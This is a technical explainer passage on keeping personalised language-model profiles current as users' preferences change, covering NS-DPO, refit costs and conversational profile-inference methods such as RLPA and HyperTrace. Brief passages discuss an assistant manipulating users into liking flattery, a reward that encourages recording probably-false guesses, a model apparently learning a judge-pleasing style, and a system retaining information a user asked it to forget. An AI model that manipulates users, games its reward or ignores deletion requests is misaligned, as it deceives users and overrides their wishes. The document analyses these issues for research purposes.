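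The researchers separate long-term preferences from short-term ones, such as an interest in a place someone is about to visit. A language model suggests a preference that might explain each action, and the system looks for other actions that support the suggestion. An explicit action counts for one point and an implicit one for half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, while a short-term one needs three. The system treats an isolated contradiction as noise, but takes repeated contradictions as a sign that the preference may have changed.

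The resulting histories include interests that strengthen, appear, fade or flare up briefly. They show how varied interests are within a month, but are a poor guide to how long interests last, because thirty days is too short to distinguish a hobby from a month-long craze. The high threshold for long-term preferences also favors interests that keep recurring, so those that meet it will look more persistent than interests in general.

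A more basic problem is that each history mixes the actions of different people. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools about ten people with similar interests and draws each "user" from the pool. If a user's interest in running seems to fade halfway through the month, one runner may have lost interest, or the later actions may have come from other people. What people engage with also depends on what the platform shows them, so an interest can seem to fade because the platform stopped showing posts about it.

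### What a fixed profile can hold

None of these studies followed what individuals want from a chatbot over several years, so any rule about what to store is partly guesswork. A broad trait will probably stay accurate for years if it comes from a questionnaire or many observations. When a preference is strong, a record of whether the user likes or dislikes something is more likely to stay accurate than a record of exactly how much. Someone who rates quiet restaurants 6 out of 7 will usually still like them two weeks later, but the rating may well be 5 or 7.

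A fixed profile can also hold preferences that depend on the situation, if it records the situation. Interests tied to a holiday, a purchase or an illness need an end date. Preferences tied to a job, a home or a level of skill can last for years and then change quickly, so it helps to record what they depend on.

The wording of a profile entry affects how long it stays accurate. Li and colleagues cite the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, who treated tastes as stable and explained apparent changes by people's accumulated experience. On this view, the programmer in the first example always wanted explanations suited to their level, and only the level changed. The entry "wants every step explained" was wrong within a year, but "wants explanations at their own level" could stay accurate indefinitely. The second entry is less informative, though, because the model still has to work out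 the person's current level.

Developers can easily take these precautions with a written profile. But a user embedding or a private adapter stores all its information about a person in the same numbers, so a developer can't make the information about the holiday expire without affecting the rest.

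## Why does a model trained on past preferences go out of date?

The DPO loss does not account for the date of a choice, so a comparison from two years ago counts as much as one from this morning.

Take a user with 100 preference pairs who chose the longer answer in the first 80 and then, after changing jobs, the shorter answer in the last 20. Let $s$ again be the reward of the long answer minus that of the short one. The loss is

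$$-80\log\sigma(s) - 20\log\sigma(-s)$$

and it is smallest where $\sigma(s) = 0.8$. The fitted model gives this user an 80% chance of preferring the long answer, although they have just rejected it 20 times in a row. The arithmetic is the same as for the ten users who disagreed about length, except that the majority is now the user's own past.

The model's output is even more one-sided. If the reference model is equally likely to write either answer, the trained model with $\beta = 0.5$ writes the long one 94% of the time. The user would have to choose the short answer 81 times before the fitted probability fell below one half.

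*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary DPO can't distinguish changes of preference from label noise, because its loss ignores the order of a user's choices. A user whose preference changed, and who picked the long answer four times in five overall, would produce the same fit as someone who had always picked it at that rate, in no particular order.

Most alignment methods assume that people's preferences are fixed, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), and personalised methods often do too. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which describes a reward model with a few weights for each user, lists this assumption among its limitations. It adds that existing benchmarks mainly provide snapshots of people's preferences, which makes the problem hard to study.

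### The same failure in other kinds of profile

A probe fitted to a questionnaire uses answers from a single day, so if the person changes, it stays wrong until they spend another 10 to 20 minutes on the questions. A steering vector averaged over past interactions instead mixes old and new preferences. If 80 interactions each contribute a vector towards long answers and 20 later ones each contribute an equal vector the other way, the average still points towards long answers, at 60% of its full strength.

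A P-DPO embedding fitted to the 100 pairs would also tend towards 0.8, since the personal half of its loss is ordinary DPO. The developer can't edit one preference separately, so they have to refit the embedding.

A written profile can fail more completely, because an entry such as "prefers long answers" applies in full until someone changes it. But it is also the easiest to correct, since users can edit a sentence themselves, without training or new preference pairs. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that keeps an explicit memory of preferences and can replace an outdated entry, such as a favourite drink. Deciding when to make the edit is harder. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) frames this as a choice between revising the profile, preserving it, and keeping the new observation separate.

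*SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) provides evidence about private adapters from real people's writing over time. It divided the histories of 100 researchers into five periods and trained OPPU adapters to write each person's next abstracts. The table shows the word overlap between the generated abstracts and what the person wrote.

| Adapter's training data | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
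|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything so far | 0.319 | 0.305 | 0.292 | 0.282 |
| Current period only | 0.321 | 0.320 | 0.316 | 0.318 |
| No adapter | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.300 | 0.298 |

By the third period, the adapter with the longest history was worse than no adapter. Outdated data may be only part of the reason. When Kim and Kim updated the adapter on a random 30% of the interactions, the average score was 0.312, compared with 0.300 when they used all of them, so too much training probably contributed. On product reviews, the score of the adapter trained on everything fell only from 0.310 to 0.306. A researcher's abstracts also change when the researcher moves to a new topic, even if their taste in writing stays the same.

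### Weighting each pair by its age

Son and colleagues' method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), adds the missing date to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NS}} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(x_i,y_{w,i})}{\rho(x_i,y_{l,i})}\right)$$

Time is divided into steps. $t_i$ is the step at which someone made choice $i$, and $T$ is the present. The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Pairs from the latest step have a weight of 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

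Suppose the user in the example supplied one pair per step, and $\gamma = 0.95$. The weights of the 20 new pairs add up to 12.8 and those of the 80 old pairs to 7.1. The fitted probability of preferring the long answer is therefore $7.1/(7.1+12.8)$, or about 0.35. With this discount, the model favours short answers after 14 short choices instead of 81.

Unequal weights, however, leave the model with less evidence to learn from. A standard measure of this is the effective number of pairs, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of pair $i$. It equals the actual number when all the weights are the same. Here it falls from 100 to about 38.5.

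The last column of the table shows how this affects a different user, who has always preferred long answers 70% of the time. It gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between the fitted share and the true 70%.

| Discount $\gamma$ | Fitted probability of "long" for the user who changed | Effective number of pairs | Standard error for the user who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 0.80 | 100 | 4.6 points |
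| 0.99 | 0.71 | 92 | 4.8 points |
| 0.97 | 0.52 | 60 | 5.9 points |
| 0.95 | 0.35 | 38.5 | 7.4 points |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 19 | 10.5 points |
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 9 | 15.3 points |

A stronger discount lets the model adapt faster to the first user's change, but it makes the model's estimate of the second user's preferences noisier. Ordinary DPO would have worked better for the second user.

Son and colleagues also prove a limit on regret, which is how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one when judged by current preferences. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order

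$$d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $d$ is the number of features that determine a response's reward, and $B_T$ is the total distance that the true preferences move. If $B_T$ stays the same, four times as much data lowers this limit by about 30%. Comparable limits for fixed preferences fall by half.

The proof covers only log-linear policies, a much simpler class than full language models. It also assumes that every time step contains some data and that the developer knows a limit on $B_T$. The recommended discount, $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, depends on that limit, which nobody knows for a real user. If preferences keep changing at a steady rate, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$, so the guarantee gets weaker as data accumulates. The guarantee is most useful when the changes slow down or stop.

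### How NS-DPO did when preferences moved

The main experiments trained LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B on three kinds of data, each spread over 100 time steps. To simulate gradual change, Son and colleagues used survey questions on global issues. The preferred answers followed US opinion for the first 33 steps, shifted gradually to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion over the next 33, and followed that country's opinion for the rest. The test used new questions and the second country's opinions.

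NS-DPO ranked more than 60% of the test pairs correctly, compared with around 55% for ordinary DPO, a gap the researchers describe as nearly 10%. Adding the time step to the prompt made no meaningful difference to ordinary DPO, so the model didn't learn by itself that later answers mattered more.

To test sudden change, they labelled pairs with one reward model up to a certain step and a different one afterwards. The gap between NS-DPO and ordinary DPO reached 20% when the change came late and reversed most of the labels. The two methods did about equally well when the change reversed 70% of the labels or fewer, and when nothing changed.

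In a third dataset, which switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, the researchers calculated the discount $\gamma$ from the date of the switch. Their formula gives about 0.91 for a switch at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. A real system wouldn't know the date, but the discount may not need to be exact. In a small synthetic test, accuracy stayed above 80% for every $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97.

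All the drift was simulated, and the whole dataset changed on one schedule. Real users change at different times, and some hardly change at all. If one user in ten has changed, using a discount of 0.95 for everyone makes the other nine users' profiles noisier without improving them. The personal half of P-DPO's loss could include these weights, with a separate $\gamma$ for each user, but the system would then have to estimate how fast each user changes.

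The experiments also had far more data than one person supplies. The survey dataset contained 10,000 pairs, so a discount of 0.95 still left an effective number of about 3,850 pairs. Noise that is negligible at that size becomes serious for one person with 100 pairs.

NS-DPO treats a user's latest preference as the right one to serve. This is less clearly right when the assistant helped to produce that preference, for example if a user has come to like flattery after months of receiving it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that assuming fixed preferences can implicitly reward a system for influencing its users. It compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. Discounting old preference pairs keeps a model current but does not address the problem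 of influence.

### Updating each user separately

Son and colleagues left for future work an online version that would learn as new choices arrive. Other researchers have since built systems that update continually, though not by discounting preference pairs.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on a user's follow-up messages. Suppose the model writes a chatty email and the user replies "make it more formal". The system puts this reply into the prompt and recalculates the probability of each token in the original email:

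$$A_i = \log p_{\text{after}}(y_i) - \log p_{\text{before}}(y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is a token of the email, and $p_{\text{after}}$ and $p_{\text{before}}$ are the probabilities the model gives it with and without the user's reply in the prompt. Words such as "Hey" become less likely when the complaint is in the prompt, so $A_i$ is negative and training makes them rarer. An unrelated follow-up leaves the probabilities almost unchanged, so the model learns little from it.

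The researchers reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The model quickly reversed what it had learned. Old choices can't outweigh new ones because the system uses each interaction only once, when it happens. But a language model both played the user and judged the results, and doing this for real users would require training separate weights for each one.

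Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, leave the language model alone and train a small network to choose which of several responses to show. For each user, the system tracks a running average of its prediction errors:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} = 0.3\,\varepsilon_{\text{old}} + 0.7\,\lvert\text{actual rating} - \text{predicted rating}\rvert$$

Ratings run from 0 to 1. If the average error was 0.1 and the next prediction is off by 0.6, the average rises to 0.45. The system then tries responses whose ratings are less certain for that user, while users it predicts well keep getting the response with the highest predicted rating. After a surprising error, it also lowers its confidence in the features involved in that prediction but not in the others, since someone who now wants shorter answers probably still wants accurate ones.

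They tested this on PRISM by reversing all the ratings of some users after the initial training.

| Method | Average rating, half of users reversed | Average rating, three quarters reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Random choice | 0.542 | 0.537 |
| Updates, always showing the best guess | 0.601 | 0.621 |
| PEARL | 0.641 | 0.667 |

With three quarters of the users' preferences reversed, the outdated model did worse than choosing at random. Ordinary updating recovered more of the loss than PEARL's additions did. With half the users' preferences reversed, a method that discarded everything outside a recent window scored at most 0.560. When no users' preferences changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and ordinary updating scored 0.684.

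Real people rarely reverse every preference at once. The test also doesn't isolate PEARL's main idea, selective forgetting, because a user who reverses every preference has no unchanged ones to protect.

### The cost of refitting

Training something for every user and keeping it current multiply each other's costs:

$$\text{yearly cost} = \text{users} \times \text{refits per user per year} \times \text{cost per fit}$$

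This example has a million users, each with an OPPU adapter. Training one adapter takes about 20 seconds, so at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, each training run costs about 1.1 cents. The last column of the table assumes a hypernetwork that generates adapters 33 times faster, the speedup Tan and colleagues report for theirs.

| Refits for each user | GPU hours a year, trained adapters | Cost, trained adapters | Cost, generated adapters |
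|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 67,000 | $133,000 | $4,000 |
| Weekly | 289,000 | $578,000 | $17,000 |
| Daily | 2.03 million | $4.1 million | $122,000 |

Monthly refitting costs 13 cents per user per year, which most subscription services could afford. That cost depends heavily on the time per fit. At six minutes, roughly what Thonet and colleagues needed for each full reward model, monthly refitting would cost $2.4 million. The table also leaves out repeated safety tests.

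Longer histories increase the computation further if every refit uses all the data so far. Twelve monthly refits then process 78 months' worth of data instead of 12. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with 20,000 tokens of history, retraining an OPPU adapter takes more than 100 times as much computation as updating a WASP adapter. WASP keeps a fixed-size summary of the user in learned numbers, processes only the new interactions and generates a new adapter. Discounting also reduces the computation. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a pair that is 90 steps old has a weight of 1%, so the developer can drop it.

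Updating a shared model doesn't require a separate training run for each user. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a recommendation system whose developers use 16 GPUs to rerun DPO repeatedly on new feedback, updating one model for all users.

For individual users, the main limit may be the supply of new preference pairs rather than computing. The user in the example needed 14 new pairs to reverse the preference the model had learned at $\gamma = 0.95$. Someone who compares two responses once a week would take more than three months to supply them, and refitting the model every day wouldn't shorten that time.

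### When should a system refit?

The simplest policy is to refit on a fixed schedule, but this wastes computation on people who haven't changed and can leave others with an outdated model until the next refit. A system could instead refit when its predictions start to fail, which PEARL's error average would allow it to detect.

Using prediction errors to detect changed preferences can cause false alarms. Suppose a user prefers long answers 80% of the time and hasn't changed. The chance that three choices in a row are all short is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. If three short choices set off an alarm, about 8,000 of a million such users would trigger it on any given three choices. Requiring six in a row cuts this to about 64, but the system then takes twice as long to notice users who really have changed. Prediction errors also reveal a change only if users see alternatives, so a system that always writes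 long answers may never detect that someone would now choose a short one.

WASP uses a running total instead of a streak. For each new interaction, it compares how well the personalised and unpersonalised models predict what the user wrote. The total rises when personalisation helps less than expected and falls when it helps more, but never drops below zero. The system updates the adapter once the total reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.25 produced more updates but raised word overlap only from 0.369 to 0.371.

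Even when a system detects a change, retraining may not be worth the cost. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, studied this for ordinary classifiers and found that systems that retrain whenever they detect a change do so far too often when retraining is expensive. Their method forecasts how accurate the old and new models would be and weighs the difference against the cost of retraining.

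A simplified version shows how the price should affect the schedule. Suppose a fit costs $c$ and the daily harm from an outdated profile grows by $h$ for every day since the last fit. With $\tau$ days between fits, the average daily cost is $c/\tau + h\tau/2$, which is lowest at

$$\tau = \sqrt{2c/h}$$

A fit that costs 100 times as much should therefore happen a tenth as often. The value of $h$ is hard to find because it depends on how fast the person changes and how much a poorly matched answer bothers them.

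Xie and colleagues' tests on real users' dated writing give a rough idea of the harm from not updating a model. On product reviews, an adapter based only on the first part of each user's history achieved 89% of the improvement in word overlap that continual updates gave over an unpersonalised model. On research abstracts, it achieved 42%, though the full improvement was less than one point. Continual updates also had more data to learn from, so these gaps probably overstate the harm from outdated preferences alone.

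## Can a model be trained to revise its profile of the user during a conversation?

Refitting a user's adapter or embedding has to wait for new data and a training run. A developer can instead train one model, shared by all users, to work out what each person is like as they talk. The model writes a text profile, revises it after every message and uses it to reply. The developer doesn't have to train anything separately for each user, and the system can respond to a change in the user within the same conversation.

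In *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) call their version of this training "reinforcement learning for personalised alignment" (RLPA). A different team built PACIFIC.

### How RLPA learns to fill in a profile

The training needs users whose true profiles are known, so RLPA uses simulated ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, receives a profile with ten fields, such as age, occupation, interests and personality traits, and plays someone who has just added a new friend on social media. It is instructed to be distant at first, to reveal at most 15% of the profile in each message, and to object bluntly to flattery and repetition.

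At each turn, the model in training reads the conversation so far and writes its current estimate of the profile, followed by a reply. The estimate earns a profile reward, the F1 score:

$$R^{\text{profile}} = \frac{2\,\lvert \hat{P} \cap P \rvert}{\lvert \hat{P} \rvert + \lvert P \rvert}$$

$P$ is the set of entries in the true profile, $\hat{P}$ is the set the model wrote down, and $\lvert \hat{P} \cap P \rvert$ is the number that match. Suppose the true profile has six entries: 34 years old, nurse, lives in Leeds, likes hiking, likes old films, blunt. The model has written "nurse", "likes hiking", "likes cooking" and "blunt". Three of its four entries match the six in the true profile, so the reward is $2 \times 3 / (4 + 6) = 0.6$.

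The F1 score penalises both omissions and wrong entries, but it still encourages guessing. In this example, adding a fifth entry raises the expected reward if the entry has more than a 30% chance of being right. In general the threshold is half the current score, so the model can raise its expected reward by adding entries that are probably false.

GPT-4o-mini is also used to compute the response reward, by judging whether the user would want to keep chatting. A reply scores 1 if it is natural, relevant, logical, engaging and informative, and 0 otherwise. Human annotators agreed with these scores on 87% of 300 replies.

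Zhao and colleagues sum the two rewards at every turn and use PPO to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on conversations of up to ten turns with users drawn from 3,821 profiles. Nobody has to write example replies for it to copy. After training, the weights stay fixed, and all the system's information about a user is in the conversation and the profile.

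### Ten turns with a new user

The main test used 74 new profiles from ALOE, a benchmark of personalised conversations. GPT-4o judged every reply, and the score for a turn is in effect the percentage of the 74 users whose reply passed. The DPO and supervised fine-tuning baselines used the same 3-billion-parameter model. The last column is calculated from the published scores for each turn.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Reported average | Average of turns 3–10 |
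|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPA | 62.2 | 73.0 | 79.7 | 73.4 | 75.3 |
| DPO | 6.8 | 70.3 | 52.7 | 45.3 | 59.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.7 | 59.5 | 55.4 | 44.3 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o, told to criticise and revise its replies | 13.5 | 89.2 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 86.5 |

RLPA's average is far above those of DPO and supervised fine-tuning, but much of its lead comes from the start of the conversation. The user's first message was always "Hello", which reveals nothing about them, yet RLPA already scored 62. It had probably learned the short, chatty style that the judge rewards. From turn 3 onwards, RLPA leads DPO by 16 points instead of 28, and GPT-4o scores higher than RLPA. The reported DPO average also seems wrong, since the ten scores behind it average 49.9.

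RLPA had another advantage over the baselines, because only RLPA was trained with the test's judging instructions. Its response reward used them with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, while the test used GPT-4o. Training on the response reward alone gave an average of 66.2, and training on the profile reward alone gave 45.5. Training the model to infer the profile as well as to score highly on the response reward raised the average by about 7 points over the response reward alone.

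On profiles with unfamiliar fields, RLPA scored 52.7 and DPO scored 27.3. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, by a separate team, repeated the ALOE comparison with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-5.1 as the judge. RLPA scored 75.8 and DPO scored 64.3, so RLPA still led with a different model and judge, but by less. An untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 77.3 on the same test.

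### When the user changes at turn 6

Zhao and colleagues tested adaptation by changing the simulated user's profile at turn 6. DPO's score fell from 71.6 to 25.7 and barely recovered. RLPA scored 70.3 at turn 6 and 82.4 by turn 9.

DPO's sharp drop shows that the change affected the judge's scores, and RLPA handled it much better. But a score of 70 at turn 6 is weak evidence that RLPA had detected the change, because it scored 62 when it had no information about the user. The accuracy of the profile after turn 6 would be more direct evidence, but the published result covers only reply quality. With 74 users, each score also has a sampling error of about five points, so the rise to 82.4 is only slightly larger than chance could produce.

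RLPA also trained only with simulated users whose profiles stayed the same throughout. The model learned to correct its wrong guesses, and this skill seems to have carried over to entries that were once right but had become outdated. If the nurse in the example gave up hiking for chess, the reward for the old estimate would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, and replacing "hiking" with "chess" would bring it back to 0.6. Adding such changes to the training conversations would be easy and would teach revision directly.

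A longer test ran for 70 turns with a fixed user profile. The accuracy of RLPA's profile rose from 9 at turn 1 to 53 at turn 50, then fell to 49 by turn 70. It levelled off because the simulated user had revealed only about half of its profile, which limited what RLPA could record. RLPA came close to that limit, which is good evidence that it collects and keeps what users tell it. The test provides little evidence about whether RLPA can revise a profile, since the user's profile never changed.

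Each test took place within a single conversation. Zhao and colleagues leave use over many sessions to future work, though most outdated profiles would come from such use. Someone who changes jobs in March may not ask for help again until May, and may never mention that their old preferences no longer apply.

### How much can simulated users teach?

Li and colleagues also rely on simulation in *HorizonBench*, because nobody observes a real user's true preferences, so we can't tell from real conversations which profile or response was correct. RLPA also needs the true profile to calculate its profile reward.

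The drawback is that the model learns to profile users from GPT-4o-mini's imitation of a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks, each carried out with an AI agent. On a 100-point scale of similarity to human users, GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1 and the best simulator 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. GPT-4o-mini's lowest score was 40.6, for communication style.

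Simulated users tended to be too cooperative. They gave all the relevant information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they quietly tried something else instead of complaining. They also rated the agent more generously than people did. In RLPA, a cooperative user would give the model clearer clues and make the reward easier to earn. RLPA instructs its simulated user to be distant and reveal little, which should correct some of this. These findings also come from customer service, which is quite different from the casual chat in RLPA.

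The errors differ between groups of people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English. A model trained on simulated users may therefore profile some real users less accurately than others.

Simulation can still be good enough to compare systems. *MirrorBench* (2026) notes that in *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulators with user profiles ranked AI assistants much as human judges did, though only for maths tutoring and document writing. RLPA's lead over DPO may therefore be real even if the scores are too high.

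Another response is to make simulated users messier. In *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) add a model that inserts typos, removes details and makes users contradict themselves or change their minds mid-request. They used about 10,000 such conversations to train a model that infers a profile from past conversations and rewrites the user's next prompt to suit it. On a test set built from real interactions, this raised a judge's personalisation score from 5.5 to about 7.2 out of 10 and left task performance almost unchanged. The result is encouraging but doesn't show how much the added noise contributed.

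### Updating from the old profile and the newest message

RLPA rereads the conversation at every turn. PersonalAgent, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues*, reads only its previous profile and the latest message. (A different Zhang led the work on compressing responses to 32 numbers.) Its update rule is

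$$p_{n+1} = \arg\max_{q}\; \pi(q \mid p_n, u_{n+1})$$

where $p_n$ is the profile after turn $n$, $u_{n+1}$ is the user's next message, and the model $\pi$ writes the new profile $q$ that it considers most likely. The profile has 11 broad categories and more than 300 narrower ones.

Training uses the same kind of reinforcement learning as POPI, with six versions of the profile updates for each conversation. A turn earns a reward of 1 only if the update is complete, informative, consistent and free of invented details. This all-or-nothing rule discourages the guessing that F1 allows. When Zhang and colleagues used F1 as the reward instead, the results were worse on all three of their benchmarks.

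They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The table shows how accurately each method identified users' preferences, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Method | PrefEval, with irrelevant dialogue added | ALOE | ALOE-Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 61.9% | 70.8% | 34.7% |
| DPO | 72.2% | 78.4% | 49.6% |
| ReAct, a general agent method | 74.0% | 73.7% | 54.2% |
| PersonalAgent | 78.8% | 87.5% | 68.4% |

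In ALOE-Unseen, the user asks for something that depends on a preference they haven't revealed. For example, they might ask for a restaurant recommendation without having mentioned an allergy. A good system recognizes that information is missing and asks for it. PersonalAgent's large lead here is partly due to extra training on this kind of example. Asking also helps after the user's preferences change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* reports that agents adapted faster when they could both ask before acting and learn from corrections afterwards.

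Irrelevant dialogue reduced PersonalAgent's PrefEval accuracy by 6%, compared with 13% for retrieval and 20% for methods that reason over the conversation. This tests whether the system remembers a preference, not whether it can replace one. With the compact update, the model also can't recover a dropped entry from earlier messages. If each turn's update had a 1% chance of losing a given entry, about 60% of entries would remain after 50 turns.

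### When revising is the mistake

A system that revises easily can also revise wrongly. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* tests for this with simulated users who first establish a preference and then say something ambiguous, contradict themselves or come under social pressure. Its own method, CORE, keeps a probability for each possible value of a preference and decides whether to commit new evidence, defer it or ignore it. When it commits, the update is

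$$b_{\text{new}}(v) \propto b_{\text{old}}(v)\, e^{\,g\,\Delta(v)}$$

where $b(v)$ is the probability of value $v$, $\Delta(v)$ is how strongly the latest message supports it, and $g$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the update. Suppose the system is 80% sure that a user prefers tea to coffee, and a message favours coffee by 2 units. With $g = 0.5$ the probability of tea falls to 60%, and with $g = 1$ it falls to 35%. If the system defers or ignores the message, the probability stays at 80%.

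After a preference was established, CORE wrote unresolved contradictions into the profile 9 percentage points less often than RLPA. When the pressure came before any clear preference, RLPA recorded unsupported evidence 31.6% of the time and CORE 20.9%. RLPA has no explicit step for accepting or rejecting evidence, so the researchers had to infer its decisions from its behaviour. In complete conversations, human raters scored CORE 11.7% higher than RLPA overall, but only 4.7% higher for response quality.

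### Keeping several explanations open

*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) keeps five competing hypotheses about what the user wants, to avoid choosing one profile too early. Each hypothesis is a sentence, such as "prefers concise implementation details", with a weight. The method runs on an ordinary language model without any training.

When the user chooses between responses, the language model scores every response as each hypothesis would. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into the probability of the user's actual choice, and HyperTrace updates the weights:

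$$w_{\text{new}}^{(k)} \propto w_{\text{old}}^{(k)}\, \hat{P}(\text{choice} \mid h^{(k)})$$

Here $h^{(k)}$ is hypothesis $k$ and $w^{(k)}$ is its weight. For example, the hypothesis "wants short answers" might start with a weight of 60% and "wants cautious answers" with 40%. The user then picks a long, cautious answer, which had a probability of 20% under the first hypothesis and 70% under the second. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.12 and 0.28, which normalize to new weights of 30% and 70%. A second choice with the same probabilities would move them to 11% and 89%.

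Because the weights are multiplied together, old choices count as much as new ones, as in ordinary DPO. HyperTrace limits this effect by rewriting or replacing hypotheses as evidence arrives. It merges near-duplicates and fills the free places with new hypotheses. Turns that reveal no preference, such as greetings, made up 49% of the turns in PRISM, and HyperTrace skips them.

At the end of a session, the system saves its hypotheses with topic labels, so that it can retrieve the relevant ones next time. The new session counts for a share $\alpha$ of each saved weight:

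$$\alpha = \left(1 - e^{-n}\right)\sqrt{1 - H}$$

Here $n$ is the number of usable turns, and $H$ measures how evenly the final weights are spread, from 0 when one hypothesis has all the weight to 1 when all five have equal weight. With three usable turns and $H = 0.5$, $\alpha$ is 0.67, so one short session outweighs everything saved before it. This works like NS-DPO's discount on old choices, except that a decisive session discounts the past more than an inconclusive one.

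Shen and colleagues tested HyperTrace on the recorded choices of 50 real people from PRISM and 50 simulated users from PersonaMem-v2, with GPT-5 as the language model. The table shows how often each method predicted the user's next choice after 20 turns.

| Method | PRISM | PersonaMem-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five similar past interactions in the prompt | 46.9% | 27.9% |
| Last five interactions in the prompt | 51.6% | 29.2% |
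| Running summary of preferences | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| HyperTrace | 61.4% | 37.7% |

HyperTrace leads by about 7 points on both. In PRISM, people chose between up to four responses at the start of a conversation and two after that, so guessing would be right about half the time on most later turns. An accuracy of 61% is therefore modest, and the other methods hardly beat guessing. Without the saved hypotheses, HyperTrace's accuracy fell to 54.9%, so the long-term memory accounts for much of its lead.

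The saved hypotheses are also hard to delete completely. One PersonaMem-v2 user asked the system not to remember that they read African literary classics. HyperTrace recorded the request, but it also kept hypotheses about discussing postcolonial literature, which reveal much the same information.

Users changed topics between sessions in these tests, but their preferences were never reversed. HyperTrace also needs users to choose between responses, and most conversations with an assistant offer only one. Withholding 80% of the choices from a version that uses less compute lowered its accuracy only from 58.8% to 55.7%, so an occasional comparison may be enough.

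### Learning from what users did next

Simulation isn't the only source of feedback on a profile. Kim, Shah and Wang (2026), in *Not Yet in the Profile*, use records of real behaviour and judge an update by whether it improves the next predictions:

$$r_t = J(P_{t-1}; C_{t+1}) - J(P_t; C_{t+1})$$

The reward compares $J$, the error in predicting the user's next interactions $C_{t+1}$, under the old profile $P_{t-1}$ and the new profile $P_t$. It is positive if the update reduces this error, so computing it doesn't require the user's true profile. During training, a second model with access to the user's later behaviour also guides each decision.

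Their data show why it can be wise to wait before revising a profile. After people gave a low rating to a book in a genre they usually liked, they rated that genre highly again within ten interactions 64% of the time. In film tagging, 37% of tags that were new to a user never appeared again. The UAPM system therefore keeps unconfirmed ideas about the user in a buffer, outside the profile that the answering model reads. It also keeps a rulebook on how much evidence to require from each user.

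| Method | Book ratings (error in stars) | Film tags | Answers to questions (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.743 | 46.1% | 0.398 |
| Best profile written once | 0.655 | 50.6% | 0.402 |
| Best earlier method that updates the profile | 0.594 | 49.9% | 0.341 |
| UAPM without buffer and rulebook | 0.596 | 48.2% | 0.383 |
| UAPM | 0.580 | 53.1% | 0.416 |

On film tags and question answering, every fixed profile, written once and never updated, beat every earlier updating method. On question answering, using no profile also beat those methods. UAPM did best on all three tasks, but without its buffer and rulebook it did worse than the best fixed profile on two of them. Kim and colleagues didn't include RLPA in the comparison, so it's unknown whether RLPA's gains would carry over to real behaviour.

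### What the system keeps for each user

The table compares storage for these methods with storage for probes, embeddings and adapters. The text profile sizes are rough estimates based on about four bytes per token.

| Method | Stored for each user | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| RLPA | A text profile with ten fields | Under 1 kB |
| PersonalAgent | A text profile with up to 300 or so entries | A few kB |
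| HyperTrace | Sentences with weights and topic labels | 0.2 kB each, plus vectors for finding them |
| UAPM | A profile, a buffer and a rulebook | Up to 9 kB |
| PAS | Steering vectors | 6 kB |
| P-DPO | An embedding of ten vectors | 82 kB |
| OPPU | A private adapter | 8.4 MB |

Text profiles are about the same size as steering vectors and roughly a thousand times smaller than an adapter. Like text profiles, learned vectors can separate lasting preferences from temporary ones. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system with two vectors per user, one that persists across sessions and one that resets after each session.

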